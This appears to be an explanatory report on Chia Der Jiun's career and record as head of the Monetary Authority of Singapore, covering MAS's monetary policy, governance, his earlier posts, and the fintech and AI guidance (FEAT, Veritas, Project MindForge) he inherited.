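# Chia Der Jiun: career and record as head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore

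## What does the Managing Director of Singapore's central bank do?

Chia Der Jiun has been Managing Director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, since 1 January 2024. His record matters for artificial intelligence (AI) in finance because MAS sets the rules for how Singapore's banks, insurers and payment firms use AI and helps fund their adoption of it.

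The Managing Director is the chief executive of MAS and sits on its board. A government minister, currently Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong, chairs the board. Chia and Gan both received new terms in May 2026. Chia's runs to 31 May 2028 and Gan's to 31 May 2029, according to MAS's *Changes To Monetary Authority Of Singapore Board Of Directors* (2026).

### The three jobs of MAS

MAS began work in 1971. Its governing statute, the Law Revision Commission's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Act* (1999) as it stood in August 2021, lists four "principal objects": price stability, a sound financial centre together with financial stability, prudent management of the country's foreign reserves, and the growth of Singapore as an internationally competitive financial centre. Because managing the reserves belongs with central banking, these amount to three jobs, which are central banking, regulation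 and the development of the financial sector. Chia (2026) used the same division in *Remarks on the MAS Annual Report 2025/2026*.

Most central banks try to control inflation by setting a short-term interest rate. MAS manages the exchange rate instead, because so much of what Singapore consumes comes from abroad. Exports and imports together exceed three times the country's gross domestic product, and almost 40 cents of every Singapore dollar spent at home goes on imports, according to The Star's *How Singapore's unique monetary policy works* (2026). If the Singapore dollar rises 2% against its trading partners' currencies, imports whose foreign prices are unchanged cost about 2% less in Singapore dollars, and shoppers get some of that saving. Managing the exchange rate means MAS gives up control of domestic interest rates. Because money moves freely in and out of Singapore, those rates largely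 follow foreign rates and investors' expectations for the currency.

MAS monitors the S$NEER (Singapore dollar nominal effective exchange rate), an index of the Singapore dollar against a trade-weighted basket of currencies. It lets the index float within a band whose exact limits it keeps secret, and buys or sells Singapore dollars to bring the index back if it moves outside. A policy decision changes one or more of the band's three settings. The slope determines how fast the currency strengthens or weakens over time. The level is the band's midpoint, which MAS shifts when it wants an immediate change, for instance in a recession. The width determines how much the currency may fluctuate. MAS used to announce decisions about twice a year and, according to The Star, switched to quarterly announcements in 2024, Chia's first year in office.

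MAS tightened policy in April 2026, after war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices, and again in July. In October it left the band's slope, width and level unchanged, as reported in Xinhua's *Singapore central bank keeps monetary policy unchanged as inflation outlook remains manageable* (2026). MAS still expected the energy shock to keep inflation elevated into 2027, according to Subhani's *MAS keeps Singdollar appreciation rate unchanged but warns of elevated inflation* (2026). In its October forecast, MAS also expected growth to moderate as the AI investment cycle lost momentum.

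MAS holds its reserves in foreign currencies but reports them in Singapore dollars, so their reported value falls when the Singapore dollar rises. For the year to March 2026, Chia reported investment gains of S$39.8 billion and a currency translation loss of S$16.4 billion. He added that such losses do not affect MAS's ability to conduct monetary policy.

The second job is supervision. MAS oversees banks, insurers and securities firms, which some countries split among several regulators. There were about 1,300 of these institutions at the time of the IMF's *Singapore Financial Sector Assessment Program Technical Note* (2019), and the banks alone held assets worth about six times the country's annual output. MAS approves institutions, inspects them and issues directions to them, and it can take control of one that is failing. Because the sector is large and many of its banks are branches of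 foreign groups, MAS's use of these powers can have effects outside Singapore.

The third job is developing the financial centre, which is unusual for a central bank. It covers tax incentives, training, research and grants. In his July 2026 remarks, Chia reported that the financial sector had grown 4.3% in 2025 and that Singapore had 1,900 financial technology (fintech) companies, which together had close to 10,000 staff. He promised the fintech companies more help with funding and hiring, and announced tougher cyber-security demands on banks.

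### Who decides

The Act divides authority between the board and the Managing Director. The board is responsible for "the policy and general administration" of MAS. It has a chairman, whom the President of Singapore appoints on the Cabinet's recommendation, and four to thirteen other directors. It must meet at least once every three months. It decides by simple majority, and the chairman has a casting vote. Directors and salaried officials of financial institutions that MAS licenses may not sit on the board.

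The President also appoints the Managing Director, from among the directors and on the advice of the Public Service Commission, a body that oversees senior civil service appointments. The President may refuse the advice. The Managing Director runs MAS from day to day and may exercise all its powers, subject to the Act. He can delegate those powers to his staff but remains responsible for how they use them, and he answers to the board.

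Chia has worked in the civil service as well as at MAS, so this report uses two civil service terms. The Administrative Service is the small corps of civil servants whom the government rotates through ministries and prepares for top posts. A Permanent Secretary is the most senior civil servant in a ministry, though a large ministry can have more than one.

A minister as chairman would look strange in countries that prize an independent central bank, where the usual worry is that a government short of money will press the bank to print it. Goh Keng Swee, one of the architects of Singapore's economic policy, thought this worry did not apply to Singapore, according to *A Productive Interregnum*, a history from the country's sovereign wealth fund, GIC. The government habitually ran surpluses, and the currency system of the time effectively ruled out printing money to cover a deficit, so putting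 the finance minister in charge of both the budget and monetary policy would help coordinate the two at little risk. The first board therefore had the finance minister as chairman and a Permanent Secretary from that ministry as deputy, National Library Board records show. The chairman no longer has to be the finance minister, and Gan's other portfolio is trade and industry.

The rest of the board comes from government and private business. The January 2026 list reproduced by Charltons Quantum includes the Attorney-General, a former head of the civil service, a retired partner of the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers and the managing partner of a large law firm.

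It is therefore risky to call a MAS policy "Chia's". He has wide legal powers and answers for their use, so it is fair to hold him responsible for what MAS does from day to day, but he may not have originated its policies. The board sets policy, and a minister must take changes to the law through Parliament. Chee Hong Tat, a minister and the deputy chairman of MAS, did this on Gan's behalf in October 2024 (Chee, 2024, *Insurance (Amendment) Bill*). Gan also announces MAS policies. In June 2026 he told a precious-metals conference that MAS would lift a cap on the physical gold that funds could hold under its tax incentive schemes, and Chia gave the starting date a month later.

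Outsiders can rarely see who argued for what at MAS. Under the Act, directors and staff who disclose without authority what they learn in their work commit an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. It is safest to attribute Chia's speeches to him, and the Notices, Guidelines and grants issued during his tenure to MAS.

### From binding rules to grants

MAS can respond to a new technology with tools that differ greatly in force. Apart from Acts and regulations, its strongest general tool is the Notice, which imposes binding requirements on a whole class of firms, such as all banks. MAS's *Tenets of Effective Regulation* places notices among its "legally enforceable rules". Notices are a type of direction, and breaching a direction is a criminal offence, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's guide *What are the main sources of regulatory laws in your jurisdiction?* In July 2026,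 for example, MAS was consulting on amendments to its Notices on Technology Risk Management that would require firms to follow set practices in managing their IT assets, monitoring their systems continuously, and backing up and recovering data.

Guidelines set out the practice that MAS expects. Departing from them is not an offence, but Baker McKenzie notes that how well a firm observes them may affect MAS's overall assessment of its risk. This matters to a bank because MAS also has power over its business. In November 2025 MAS consulted on AI Risk Management Guidelines. In March 2026 it consulted on Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management, which raise its expectations of how firms handle the risks of relying on outside suppliers.

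An advisory is weaker still. MAS uses it to warn firms of a danger and urge them to act, but it creates no legal duty of its own. In April 2026, MAS issued one about AI models that can find and exploit software flaws. MAS asked financial institutions to install security patches faster and to use AI in their own defences, for example to look for weaknesses before attackers did.

MAS's advice can be followed by binding requirements within months. On 1 July 2026, about three months after its April advisory, MAS began to require key institutions to carry out AI-assisted "red teaming" on critical internet-facing systems, in which a firm uses advanced AI models to search for ways criminals could disrupt its services or reach customers' data. Chia called this a new requirement but did not name the legal instrument behind it. He also said that MAS would soon expect the same institutions to submit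 full assessments and action plans.

Grants offer an incentive and bind only those who accept the money. In July 2024 MAS committed an additional S$100 million to quantum and AI technologies in finance under its Financial Sector Technology and Innovation Grant Scheme, Fintech News Singapore reported.

In a sandbox, a firm tests a new product under MAS's supervision, with some of the usual rules relaxed during the test. Firms choose whether to enter, but those that do must meet the sandbox's conditions. For example, participants in MAS's regulatory sandbox for fintech must still meet every requirement against money laundering and terrorist financing, according to the IMF's *Singapore Financial System Stability Assessment* (2019).

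### Promoter and regulator

MAS both issues the Notices and awards the grants. An agency with a duty to attract financial business has a reason to be lenient with the firms it wants to bring in. The temptation is probably greatest with a new technology, because its harms are still uncertain while the risk of losing business to a rival financial centre is clear.

The International Monetary Fund's *Financial System Stability Assessment* (2013) rated Singapore's financial regulation and supervision among the best in the world, but recommended that Singapore make sure MAS's duty to develop the financial sector did not compromise its duty to supervise it. It also suggested changing the structure of the MAS board to give supervisors more operational independence.

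Singapore acted on the first recommendation by changing the law. The Parliament of Singapore's *Monetary Authority of Singapore (Amendment) Bill* (2017) added a clause that gives a sound financial centre and financial stability priority over growing the centre when MAS pursues its objectives. The opposition Workers' Party (2017) welcomed the clause in Parliament and traced it to the IMF's 2013 review.

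The clause settles which aim takes priority, and a Managing Director can cite it when refusing an industry request. But it applies only when someone at MAS recognises that the two aims conflict, and it names no outside body to check. Most hard cases will not look like obvious conflicts, because a generous grant or a light first set of rules can seem like both good development policy and good supervision until something goes wrong.

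When the IMF returned in 2019, it found that MAS had struck "a good balance" between promoting innovation and preserving safety. But MAS's revised outsourcing guidelines no longer required financial institutions to notify it before outsourcing even critical functions, and the IMF thought this needed "a rebalancing". The IMF recommended that MAS make clear it could demand advance notice from any bank that managed such risks badly. It also warned that a failure in the sandbox could damage MAS's reputation, and asked for closer checks on participants during their experiments. MAS welcomed the assessment, repeated the finding of a good balance and agreed to review the recommendations.

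That verdict is reassuring about fintech in 2019 but much less relevant to AI now. The IMF was assessing a young industry that mostly worked in partnership with established banks, and it expected fintech to take time to become a source of systemic risk. By July 2026 Chia was describing an "urgent" need for stronger defences against AI-enabled attacks across the sector. He also said that "AI adoption must proceed in tandem with governance and guardrails", which fairly sums up how MAS defends its double role. The outsourcing point is more relevant now than the general praise, because a bank that uses AI will often rent the model from an outside company.

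In 2019 the IMF marked the 2013 suggestion about the board as "not implemented". The suggestion concerned independence from government rather than from industry, but the two are hard to separate under the present chairman. Gan is also Minister for Trade and Industry, so his job includes bringing business to Singapore, and he leads the board to which the country's chief financial supervisor answers.

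## How did Chia Der Jiun rise to the post?

Chia spent ten years in Singapore's ministries, about sixteen at MAS and three more at the Ministry of Manpower before he became Managing Director. At MAS he worked mostly on bank regulation, financial stability and reserve management. He took on senior responsibility for technology only in June 2018, a little over two years before he left MAS.

### Oxford, INSEAD and the ministries

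Chia earned a bachelor's degree in politics and economics from Oxford in 1993 and an MBA from the business school INSEAD in 2003. EMEAP's *Chia Der Jiun*, a short biography from a group of East Asian and Pacific central banks, lists the degrees. finews.asia's *MAS*, a profile from the time of his appointment, gives the years but wrongly describes his Oxford studies as unrelated to economics.

Before joining MAS, Chia served for ten years in the Administrative Service. The Public Service Division's *Permanent Secretary Appointments* (2020) lists three postings from this period: the Ministry of Trade and Industry; the Public Service Division, the part of the Prime Minister's Office that manages the civil service and trains its leaders; and the Ministry of the Environment and Water Resources, which was responsible for water supply, pollution and public hygiene. The list doesn't include dates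 or job titles.

That makes it hard to conclude much from them. finews.asia suggested that his time at the environment ministry might help him with sustainable finance, but he had left that ministry almost twenty years earlier, and the Administrative Service routinely moves its members between ministries.

### Bank regulation and the 2008 crisis

Chia joined MAS in 2004, according to the Public Service Division. He held management posts in prudential policy, banking supervision and macroeconomic surveillance, all of which deal with the danger that banks will fail. Prudential policy staff write the rules for all banks, such as how much of their owners' money must be available to absorb losses. Supervisors apply those rules to individual banks by examining their accounts and controls and pressing managers to fix weaknesses. Surveillance staff study the economy and the financial system as a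 whole. They might find that many banks have lent against the same property market and would all lose money if prices fell.

The fullest account of his work there is MAS's announcement of his appointment, reprinted in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS Announced Appointment of Chia Der Juin as Managing Director* (2023). MAS credited him with "a key role" in restructuring Singapore's local banking groups and in liberalising the banking sector, which meant opening it to more competition.

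Those reforms were already several years old when Chia joined them. When Andrew Khoo, a deputy managing director, left MAS in 2019, Menon credited him with "pioneering work" on bank liberalisation nearly 20 years earlier, according to People Matters' *MAS makes slew of senior management changes, sets up technology group*. Khoo had also worked on the policy that made banks separate their financial business from their other holdings.

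MAS also called Chia "instrumental" in setting up the Singapore Deposit Insurance Corporation. Deposit insurance repays customers, up to a limit, if their bank fails. This also makes bank runs less likely, because customers have less reason to rush to withdraw their money.

During the global financial crisis of 2008, Chia led MAS's financial stability assessments, which estimate how well banks and other firms would withstand a severe shock, such as a deep recession or a sudden loss of funding. He did not lead the whole response. Menon later credited Teo Swee Lian, deputy managing director for financial supervision until 2013, with leading the team that kept the sector safe.

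These descriptions come from an employer introducing its next chief or thanking departing staff, so they are probably generous. They show what he worked on more reliably than how much difference he made.

### Two years at the International Monetary Fund

In 2011 MAS lent Chia to the IMF, where he spent two years as Executive Director for Southeast Asia. The IMF lends to countries that have trouble paying their foreign bills and reviews its members' economies. Its Executive Board oversees this work from day to day and now has 25 members, according to the IMF's *Senior Officials of the International Monetary Fund*. An Executive Director represents a country or group of countries on the board and helps decide the IMF's loans and policies, but does not manage its staff.

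MAS said Chia contributed to the board's discussions and decisions on capital flow management, the IMF's financing programmes and its financial stability assessments of member countries. Capital flow management covers the measures a country can take when foreign money rushes in or out. Under its financing programmes, the IMF lends on conditions. It examined MAS as part of financial stability assessments in 2013 and 2019. MAS did not describe the positions Chia took.

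### Running the exchange rate and the reserves

When Chia returned, MAS promoted him from Executive Director, a rank at MAS as well as a title at the IMF, to Assistant Managing Director (Markets & Investment) on 1 September 2013 (Mondo Visione, *Senior Management Changes At Monetary Authority Of Singapore*, 2013). He succeeded Khoo, who was promoted to deputy managing director.

Chia now led the group that trades in the money and foreign exchange markets for MAS and issues the government's securities, according to The Edge Markets' *MAS appoints Leong Sing Chiong new deputy managing director*. Its work includes buying and selling Singapore dollars to keep the exchange rate index inside MAS's secret band. He was responsible for carrying out monetary policy, while the economists who advise on it worked in a separate group under Edward Robinson, whom MAS named chief economist in the same reshuffle.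 Both groups reported to Jacqueline Loh, another deputy managing director.

The group also managed the official foreign reserves, and Chia led a review of their asset allocation, which is how they are divided among currencies and broad types of investment, such as government bonds and shares. A central bank has to weigh returns against access to its money, because it may need to sell reserves quickly to support its currency. MAS's account does not include the review's conclusions or the changes that followed from it.

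He ran the group for almost five years, longer than he held any other senior post before 2024. The job gave him direct experience of the exchange rate and the reserves, two of his current responsibilities.

### Technology and payments, 2018 to 2020

On 1 June 2018 Chia became Assistant Managing Director (Corporate, HR & IT Services), LeapRate reported. This moved him from markets to MAS's internal operations, including its staff and computer systems. On 1 May 2019 he became Deputy Managing Director (Corporate Development), again succeeding Khoo.

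According to EMEAP, in that post he was responsible for risk, finance, payment system and currency operations, human resources and the reorganisation of MAS. The risk and finance work concerned MAS's own money and risks. The Singapore Government Directory lists a group in Corporate Development that manages MAS's financial resources, sets its risk management policies and issues Singapore's currency.

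The payment duties had the most direct effect on the public. MAS credited Chia with making three national systems more resilient during the COVID-19 pandemic:

- GIRO, which moves money between bank accounts for regular payments such as bills and salaries.
- FAST, which lets people and businesses send money between banks almost at once.
- MEPS+, MAS's own system, through which banks settle large payments with one another individually and in real time.

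If one of these fails, salaries may arrive late or banks may be unable to pay each other. Chia left MAS in October 2020, so he took part in this work only during the first months of the pandemic. He could also build on the work of Khoo, whom Menon had credited with improving the security and resilience of MAS's real-time settlement system.

MAS also said that Chia led the effort to transform its "technology architecture", the way its computer systems and data fit together. When he was promoted in May 2019, MAS created a Technology Group out of three existing units: data analytics, the IT department, and the department that supervises how financial firms handle technology and cyber risks. Vincent Loy, whom MAS hired from the consultancy Accenture to run the group, reported to two deputy managing directors, Chia and Ong Chong Tee, who was in charge of financial supervision. People Matters reported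 that Loy answered to both because the group was meant to support both the supervision of the financial sector and MAS's own digital transformation. Given the two men's other duties, Ong presumably oversaw the supervisory side and Chia the internal one.

MAS's FinTech & Innovation Group reported to Loh. Chia was therefore responsible for much of MAS's own use of technology, while colleagues oversaw the promotion of fintech and the supervision of banks' technology. finews.asia cited his work on payment systems as evidence of "familiarity with financial technology". That is fair if the phrase means keeping essential systems running, but the work did not involve backing start-ups or writing rules for new products. Neither MAS's 2023 account of his career nor the Public Service Division's notices about him mention AI.

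His years in bank regulation may be at least as useful to him in AI policy as his time in charge of IT. Supervisors have to ask who is accountable for a bank's AI system, how the bank tested it and what happens if it fails, and they ask much the same about its lending models and outside suppliers. His work on the reserves and at the IMF has little bearing on technology.

### Sixteen years at MAS, or eighteen?

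The sources conflict on how long Chia had worked at MAS when he left in October 2020. Menon thanked him at the time for "16 years of outstanding service", in a statement reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Senior Management Changes at Monetary Authority of Singapore*. That fits the Public Service Division's date of 2004 for his arrival. But MAS said in its 2023 announcement that he had previously served for 18 years, which would mean he started in about 2002. EMEAP and many press reports of his appointment also give the figure as 18 years.

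None of these sources explains the difference. The figure of 16 is better supported, because the Public Service Division gave 2004 as his starting year in notices from 2020, 2022 and 2023, and MAS's own figure from 2020 is consistent with that.

### The Ministry of Manpower

Chia became Second Permanent Secretary at the Ministry of Manpower on 19 October 2020. The ministry is responsible for employment law, workplace safety and the permits that foreigners need to work in Singapore. On 1 April 2022 his title changed to Permanent Secretary (Development), according to the Public Service Division's *Permanent Secretary Retirements and Appointments* (2022).

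Chia always served alongside another top civil servant at the Ministry of Manpower. Aubeck Kam was Permanent Secretary (Manpower) when Chia arrived, and Ng Chee Khern took over that post on the day Chia's title changed.

Little is on record about what Chia did at the ministry. In its 2023 announcement, MAS described specific work from each stage of his career at MAS but gave only his two titles for his three years at the ministry. The Public Service Division's notices are just as brief. This does not mean he achieved little, because the division describes achievements at length when an official retires but usually lists only posts when one moves, and ministers rather than civil servants tend to announce a ministry's policies.

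finews.asia thought the job would help him with a common concern of the financial industry, which is how to attract foreign staff while training local ones. That is plausible given what the ministry does, but there is no public evidence of his own part in its policies on either.

### The handover from Menon

Ravi Menon had led MAS since 2011, longer than anyone before him, and his term was due to end on 31 May 2023. In April 2023, Bloomberg reported that he would leave that year and that Chia was the choice to succeed him. Menon's term was then renewed from 1 June. Deccan Herald's *Singapore names Chia Der Jiun as central bank head from next year* reported a two-year renewal, while South China Morning Post's *Singapore Monetary Authority names Chia Der Jiun as Ravi Menon’s successor*, a Bloomberg report, described it as "up to two years", which allowed him to leave earlier.

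On 4 September 2023 the government announced that Menon, then 59, would retire at the end of the year and that Chia, then 52, would replace him. The news surprised the industry because Menon had renewed only three months earlier, according to FinTech Futures' *MAS appoints Chia Der Jiun as managing director*. Bloomberg's April report had made the announcement less unexpected for its readers.

Chia became Managing Director (Designate) on 1 November 2023 and took office on 1 January 2024. According to the Public Service Division's *Permanent Secretary Retirements and Appointments* (2023), he kept his post at the Ministry of Manpower until then, so he held both positions for two months. His first term ran for 29 months, to 31 May 2026.

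MAS did not say who else was considered or why Chia was preferred. His route resembles Menon's. Menon spent 16 years at MAS, left in 2003 for the Ministry of Finance, became Permanent Secretary at the Ministry of Trade and Industry and returned in 2011 as Managing Director. Chia also built his reputation at MAS, reached the rank of Permanent Secretary elsewhere and then returned to lead it, though he was away for only three years, compared with Menon's eight. In both cases the government picked someone who knew MAS well and had held one of the top jobs in a ministry, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

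Little was publicly known about Chia when he was appointed, according to finews.asia, which listed a $1.3 billion money-laundering scandal among the first problems he would face. Selena Ling, an economist at the Singapore bank OCBC, told the site that he was very experienced, but that the central bank's independence and standing were unlikely to change whoever led it.

### A second term

The second term, which MAS announced on 12 May 2026, began on 1 June and lasts two years. If Chia completes it, he will have led MAS for four years and five months, compared with more than twelve years for Menon.

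Gan, the chairman, received a three-year term in the same announcement. MAS gave no reason for the difference. Chia's shorter term is weak evidence of a plan to replace him in 2028, since Menon's last renewal, after twelve years in the job, was also for two years at most.

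## What fintech and AI policies did he take over in January 2024?

Chia took over a large fintech programme that MAS had built under Menon since 2015, and a smaller body of AI guidance. Law, licences and public money supported much of the fintech programme, but the AI guidance was voluntary.

### Experiments before rules

In *Singapore's FinTech journey*, a speech at the first Singapore FinTech Festival, Menon (2016) argued that "regulation must not front-run innovation", because early rules can stifle a useful technology. He wanted MAS to "run alongside" innovation, assessing risks as they appeared and continually considering whether to step in. MAS would regulate only when a risk became material, and in proportion to that risk. It would also weigh the old risks that a technology reduced against the new ones it created.

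For example, some firms believed that MAS disliked cloud computing, and Menon told them it had no objection. Banks could use public or private clouds if they managed the risks, such as a supplier storing several customers' data together. For robo-advisers, which use algorithms to give investment advice, he promised proposals on how firms should govern and supervise the algorithms.

The approach relies on MAS noticing in time that a risk has become material, and Menon named no general threshold for this. Chia has kept to the approach, and said in *Creating the future of finance* (Chia, 2025) that MAS had tried to regulate "in the right proportion, at the right time, to the right risk".

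Some experiments failed. MAS and several banks tried to build a shared system for checking the identity of corporate customers, but it would have cost the banks more than it saved them. In *Singapore FinTech*, Menon (2018) announced that they had paused the project and that the banks would publish what they had learned.

### The sandbox, the festival and the grants

MAS opened its regulatory sandbox in June 2016 and published the final guidelines that November. The applicant and MAS agree on the limits of each test in advance. According to Global Law Experts, MAS was willing to relax requirements such as those on capital, management experience and track record, but not those on honesty, customer confidentiality or the handling of customers' money. In 2018 MetLife's Singapore innovation lab was using the sandbox to test gestational diabetes insurance that paid out automatically.

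MAS later added a faster route for low-risk products, with preset limits. In January 2022 it introduced Sandbox Plus, which admits early adopters of a technology as well as its inventors and offers a grant to first movers, according to Lexology's *Fintech*.

The festival brings financial firms, technology companies and regulators together for several days each November. Tharman Shanmugaratnam, then chairman of MAS, launched it in New York in April 2016 to reach an international audience (Shanmugaratnam, 2016, *Promoting innovation in finance in Singapore*). Attendance rose from more than 11,000 in the first year to almost 40,000 in 2018. Menon often used the festival to announce policy, as Chia has since.

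MAS also paid for some of the experiments. It committed S$225 million over five years to fintech and set aside S$27 million of this for AI and data analytics, as Menon announced in *Singapore FinTech journey 2.0*. The AI money helped firms adopt the technology and train staff, and MAS had received more than 30 applications for it by November 2018. In August 2023, MAS renewed its innovation grants with up to S$150 million over three years.

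### Payments and digital banks

In 2016 two sets of rules applied to many electronic wallets in Singapore. Menon proposed a single licence, under which a company would follow only the rules for the payment services it offered. Parliament enacted this plan as the Payment Services Act, which took effect in January 2020. The Act also brought cryptocurrency dealers under MAS's supervision.

In December 2020 MAS chose four applicants to run banks without branches. The internet company Sea and a joint venture of the ride-hailing company Grab and the telecoms company Singtel were to receive digital full bank licences, which allow banks to serve the general public. The Chinese financial technology company Ant Group and a consortium led by Greenland Financial were to receive digital wholesale bank licences, mainly for serving businesses. MAS wanted more competition and better service for customers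 whom established banks had neglected. Chia said in 2025 that digital banks and fintech firms were using data to offer small businesses small, flexible loans, but he gave no figures.

### Tokenisation and stablecoins

Menon supported some uses of blockchain technology but opposed speculation in cryptocurrencies. In *Yes to Digital Asset Innovation, No to Cryptocurrency Speculation*, Menon (2022) listed four priorities: promising uses of shared ledgers, tokenisation, links between digital currencies, and attracting companies with sound risk management. Tokenisation means recording a financial asset or money as a digital token that can move on a shared ledger.

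MAS started Project Guardian in 2022 to test tokenisation with banks and fund managers. One attraction is that two parties can exchange assets at the same instant, so neither has to hand over its side first. Menon (2023), in *Shaping The Financial Ecosystem Of The Future*, described three trials. UBS, SBI Digital Asset Holdings and DBS had piloted a repo, a short-term loan secured on bonds, using digital bonds across Switzerland, Japan and Singapore. Franklin Templeton was testing a tokenised money market fund, and Bank of New York Mellon and OCBC were testing foreign exchange payments between different networks. The trials showed that the technology could work, but not that there was much demand for it.

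A stablecoin is a token designed to keep a fixed value against a currency. MAS had warned that if holders rushed to cash in a large stablecoin, its issuer might have to sell its reserves quickly and disrupt other markets. In August 2023 MAS announced a framework for stablecoins issued in Singapore and tied to the Singapore dollar or a major foreign currency. It requires issuers to back their coins fully with reserves and redeem them at face value within five business days.

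The framework did not yet have legal force when Chia took over. In November 2023 Menon said the necessary legal changes would take at least another year. In the meantime, MAS had given in-principle approval to three issuers whose coins would largely comply. Two years later, Chia said MAS still had to prepare the draft legislation.

### The FEAT principles

MAS's main guidance on AI dates from 12 November 2018, when it published 14 principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) covering AI and data analytics. MAS (2018) presented them as guidance to help firms strengthen their internal governance. The MindForge Consortium's *Emerging Risks and Opportunities of Generative AI for Banks* reproduces all 14.

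Under the fairness principles, a firm should not let AI-driven decisions systematically disadvantage people or groups unless it can justify this. It should also be able to justify using personal attributes, such as age or sex, as inputs. It should regularly check its data and models for accuracy, relevance and unintended bias, and make sure the models behave as designed.

The two ethics principles are that a firm's use of AI should fit its own values and codes of conduct, and that decisions made with AI should meet at least the ethical standards that apply to human decisions.

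For accountability, someone in the firm with the right authority should approve the use of AI in decisions, and senior managers and the board should know about it. The firm is responsible for models it buys as well as those it builds. Customers should be able to ask about a decision, appeal it and have it reviewed, and the firm should take account of any relevant, verified information they add.

For transparency, a firm should tell customers that it uses AI. If they ask, it should explain clearly what data about them it used to make a decision, how the data affected the decision and what the decision could mean for them.

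The principles set few measurable standards. OpenGov Asia reported that MAS said they were not meant to be prescriptive. The Gradient Institute, a research body that later worked on the fairness tests, calls them "aspirational" in *Monetary Authority of Singapore*. A bank could accept all four fairness principles without knowing when a gap between two groups was too large or what would justify it.

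### From principles to tests

In November 2019 MAS announced Veritas, a consortium of financial and technology firms that would turn the principles into practical tests, beginning with credit scoring and customer marketing. The Singapore bank UOB and the AI company Element AI developed the credit-scoring measures, according to finews.asia's *MAS to Develop Fairness Metrics in Responsible AI Framework*, while HSBC, IAG Firemark Labs and the Gradient Institute worked on marketing. The first phase ended in January 2021 with a method for assessing fairness in both areas, as announced in MAS's *Veritas Initiative Addresses Implementation Challenges In The Responsible Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

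In February 2022 the consortium, by then 27 firms, published five white papers covering all four parts of FEAT, along with free, open-source software for the fairness tests (MAS, 2022). Version 2.0 of the software, released in June 2023, improved the fairness tests and added assessments of ethics, accountability and transparency (RegTech Analyst, *Singapore's MAS launches Veritas Toolkit 2.0 for responsible AI in FinTech*, 2023).

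Under the method, a firm first turns the principles into its own policies. For each AI system, it then defines the purpose and design, prepares the data, builds and validates the model, and monitors it in use. Each stage has checklist questions, about 50 in all. For fairness, the firm sets its goals, identifies the personal attributes that matter, and looks for unintended bias.

### A worked example: credit scoring

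In this example, which uses invented figures, a bank tests a credit-scoring model on two groups of 1,000 applicants each and knows which applicants would repay. A real bank observes repayment only from the people it lends to and has to estimate it for the rest.

| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Applicants the model approves | 750 | 500 |
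| Approved applicants who would repay | 720 | 480 |
| Approval rate | 75% | 50% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 90% | 80% |
| Repayment rate among those approved | 96% | 96% |

A Veritas-style fairness assessment would compare the groups on measures like those in the last three rows. The overall approval rates differ by 25 percentage points, partly because fewer people in group B would repay. But even among people who would repay, the model approves 90% in group A and only 80% in group B. The groups are equal on the last measure, since 96% of approved borrowers in each would repay.

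At least one of the three measures must differ between the groups, however good the bank's model is. In any group, the share of applicants who are approved and would repay equals the overall approval rate multiplied by the repayment rate among those approved. It also equals the share who would repay multiplied by the approval rate among them. For group A this is 0.75 × 0.96 = 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, and for group B it is 0.50 × 0.96 = 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48. If all three measures were equal across the groups, the share who would repay would also have to be equal, but it is 0.80 in group A and 0.60 in group B.

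The bank might decide that the 10-point gap among people who would repay matters most. It could lower the required score for group B and approve 100 more applicants, of whom 60 would repay and 40 would default. The model would then approve 540 of the 600 people in group B who would repay, or 90%, which matches group A. But the repayment rate among group B's approved borrowers would fall from 96% to 90%. If each repaid loan earns S$1,000 and each default costs S$5,000, the change would cost the bank S$140,000. It would also leave 40 more people with debts they cannot repay.

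The software can calculate these gaps, but the bank has to decide which one matters, how much of a gap to accept and whether it has a good enough reason for what remains. It also has to decide whether separate cut-offs for the two groups would be fair and lawful. If the model is missing signs that applicants in group B can repay, collecting more data on them might be a better remedy. Two banks could therefore follow the same method, get the same figures and reach different decisions.

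### Project MindForge and generative AI

FEAT and the first Veritas tests came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and suited models that score or classify people. Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, raised different problems. MAS responded with Project MindForge, which Heng Swee Keat, then deputy prime minister, announced on 26 June 2023. Its members included the Singapore banks DBS, OCBC and UOB, three foreign banks, Google Cloud, Microsoft and the consultancy Accenture.

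MAS (2023) announced that on 15 November 2023 the project finished its first phase and published a summary of a risk framework for generative AI. The full paper was due in January 2024, so when Chia took office the framework had been agreed but only its summary was public. Four of the framework's seven risk areas correspond closely to FEAT. The other three are legal and regulatory risk, monitoring and stability, and cyber and data security.

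The paper concludes that the 14 principles are broadly "sufficient" for generative AI, but its detailed assessment shows that several may be hard to apply. These require a bank to check data or explain decisions, and banks usually obtain generative models from outside suppliers that may not disclose the models' training data or design. The consortium found the principle on reviewing data and models "conceptually adequate" but possibly ineffective in practice. A bank also remains accountable for a model it buys, even if it cannot explain or change it.

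The consortium also found that FEAT does not explicitly address copyright, invented answers or attacks that manipulate a model through its inputs. FEAT defines AI and data analytics as technology that "assists or replaces human decision-making", which is a poor description of a system that drafts marketing text. The consortium recommended a wider definition, generative AI examples and a clearer account of suppliers' responsibilities.

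As part of Project MindForge, UOB, Standard Chartered, HSBC, Citi, Accenture and Microsoft also built an experimental AI assistant that could summarise and compare financial regulations from several countries. They meant it to speed up compliance officers' work, not to replace their judgement.

### How much did firms use the guidance?

There is little public evidence that financial institutions widely adopted the Veritas method. The consortium had 31 members by June 2023, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium releases Veritas Toolkit version 2.0* (2023). It published lessons from seven financial institutions that had built the method into their AI governance, out of roughly 1,300 institutions that MAS supervised. Others may have done so without publicity. DataGuidance's *Singapore* noted that MAS also reviewed how some institutions applied the fairness principles,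 both on paper and in practice, and published its findings in June 2022.

Uptake may have been slow partly because firms were not yet using AI for many important decisions. MAS's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Question On Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records an August 2023 question from Tan Wu Meng, a member of Parliament, about two dangers of AI in trading. Similar models might lead many traders to make the same decisions at once, and a trading platform's AI might put the platform's interests ahead of its customers'. Lawrence Wong, then chairman of MAS, replied that the first risk was still low because firms were at a "nascent stage" of using AI for decisions, Fintech News Singapore reported. On the second, he said MAS already required firms to have controls against conflicts of interest.

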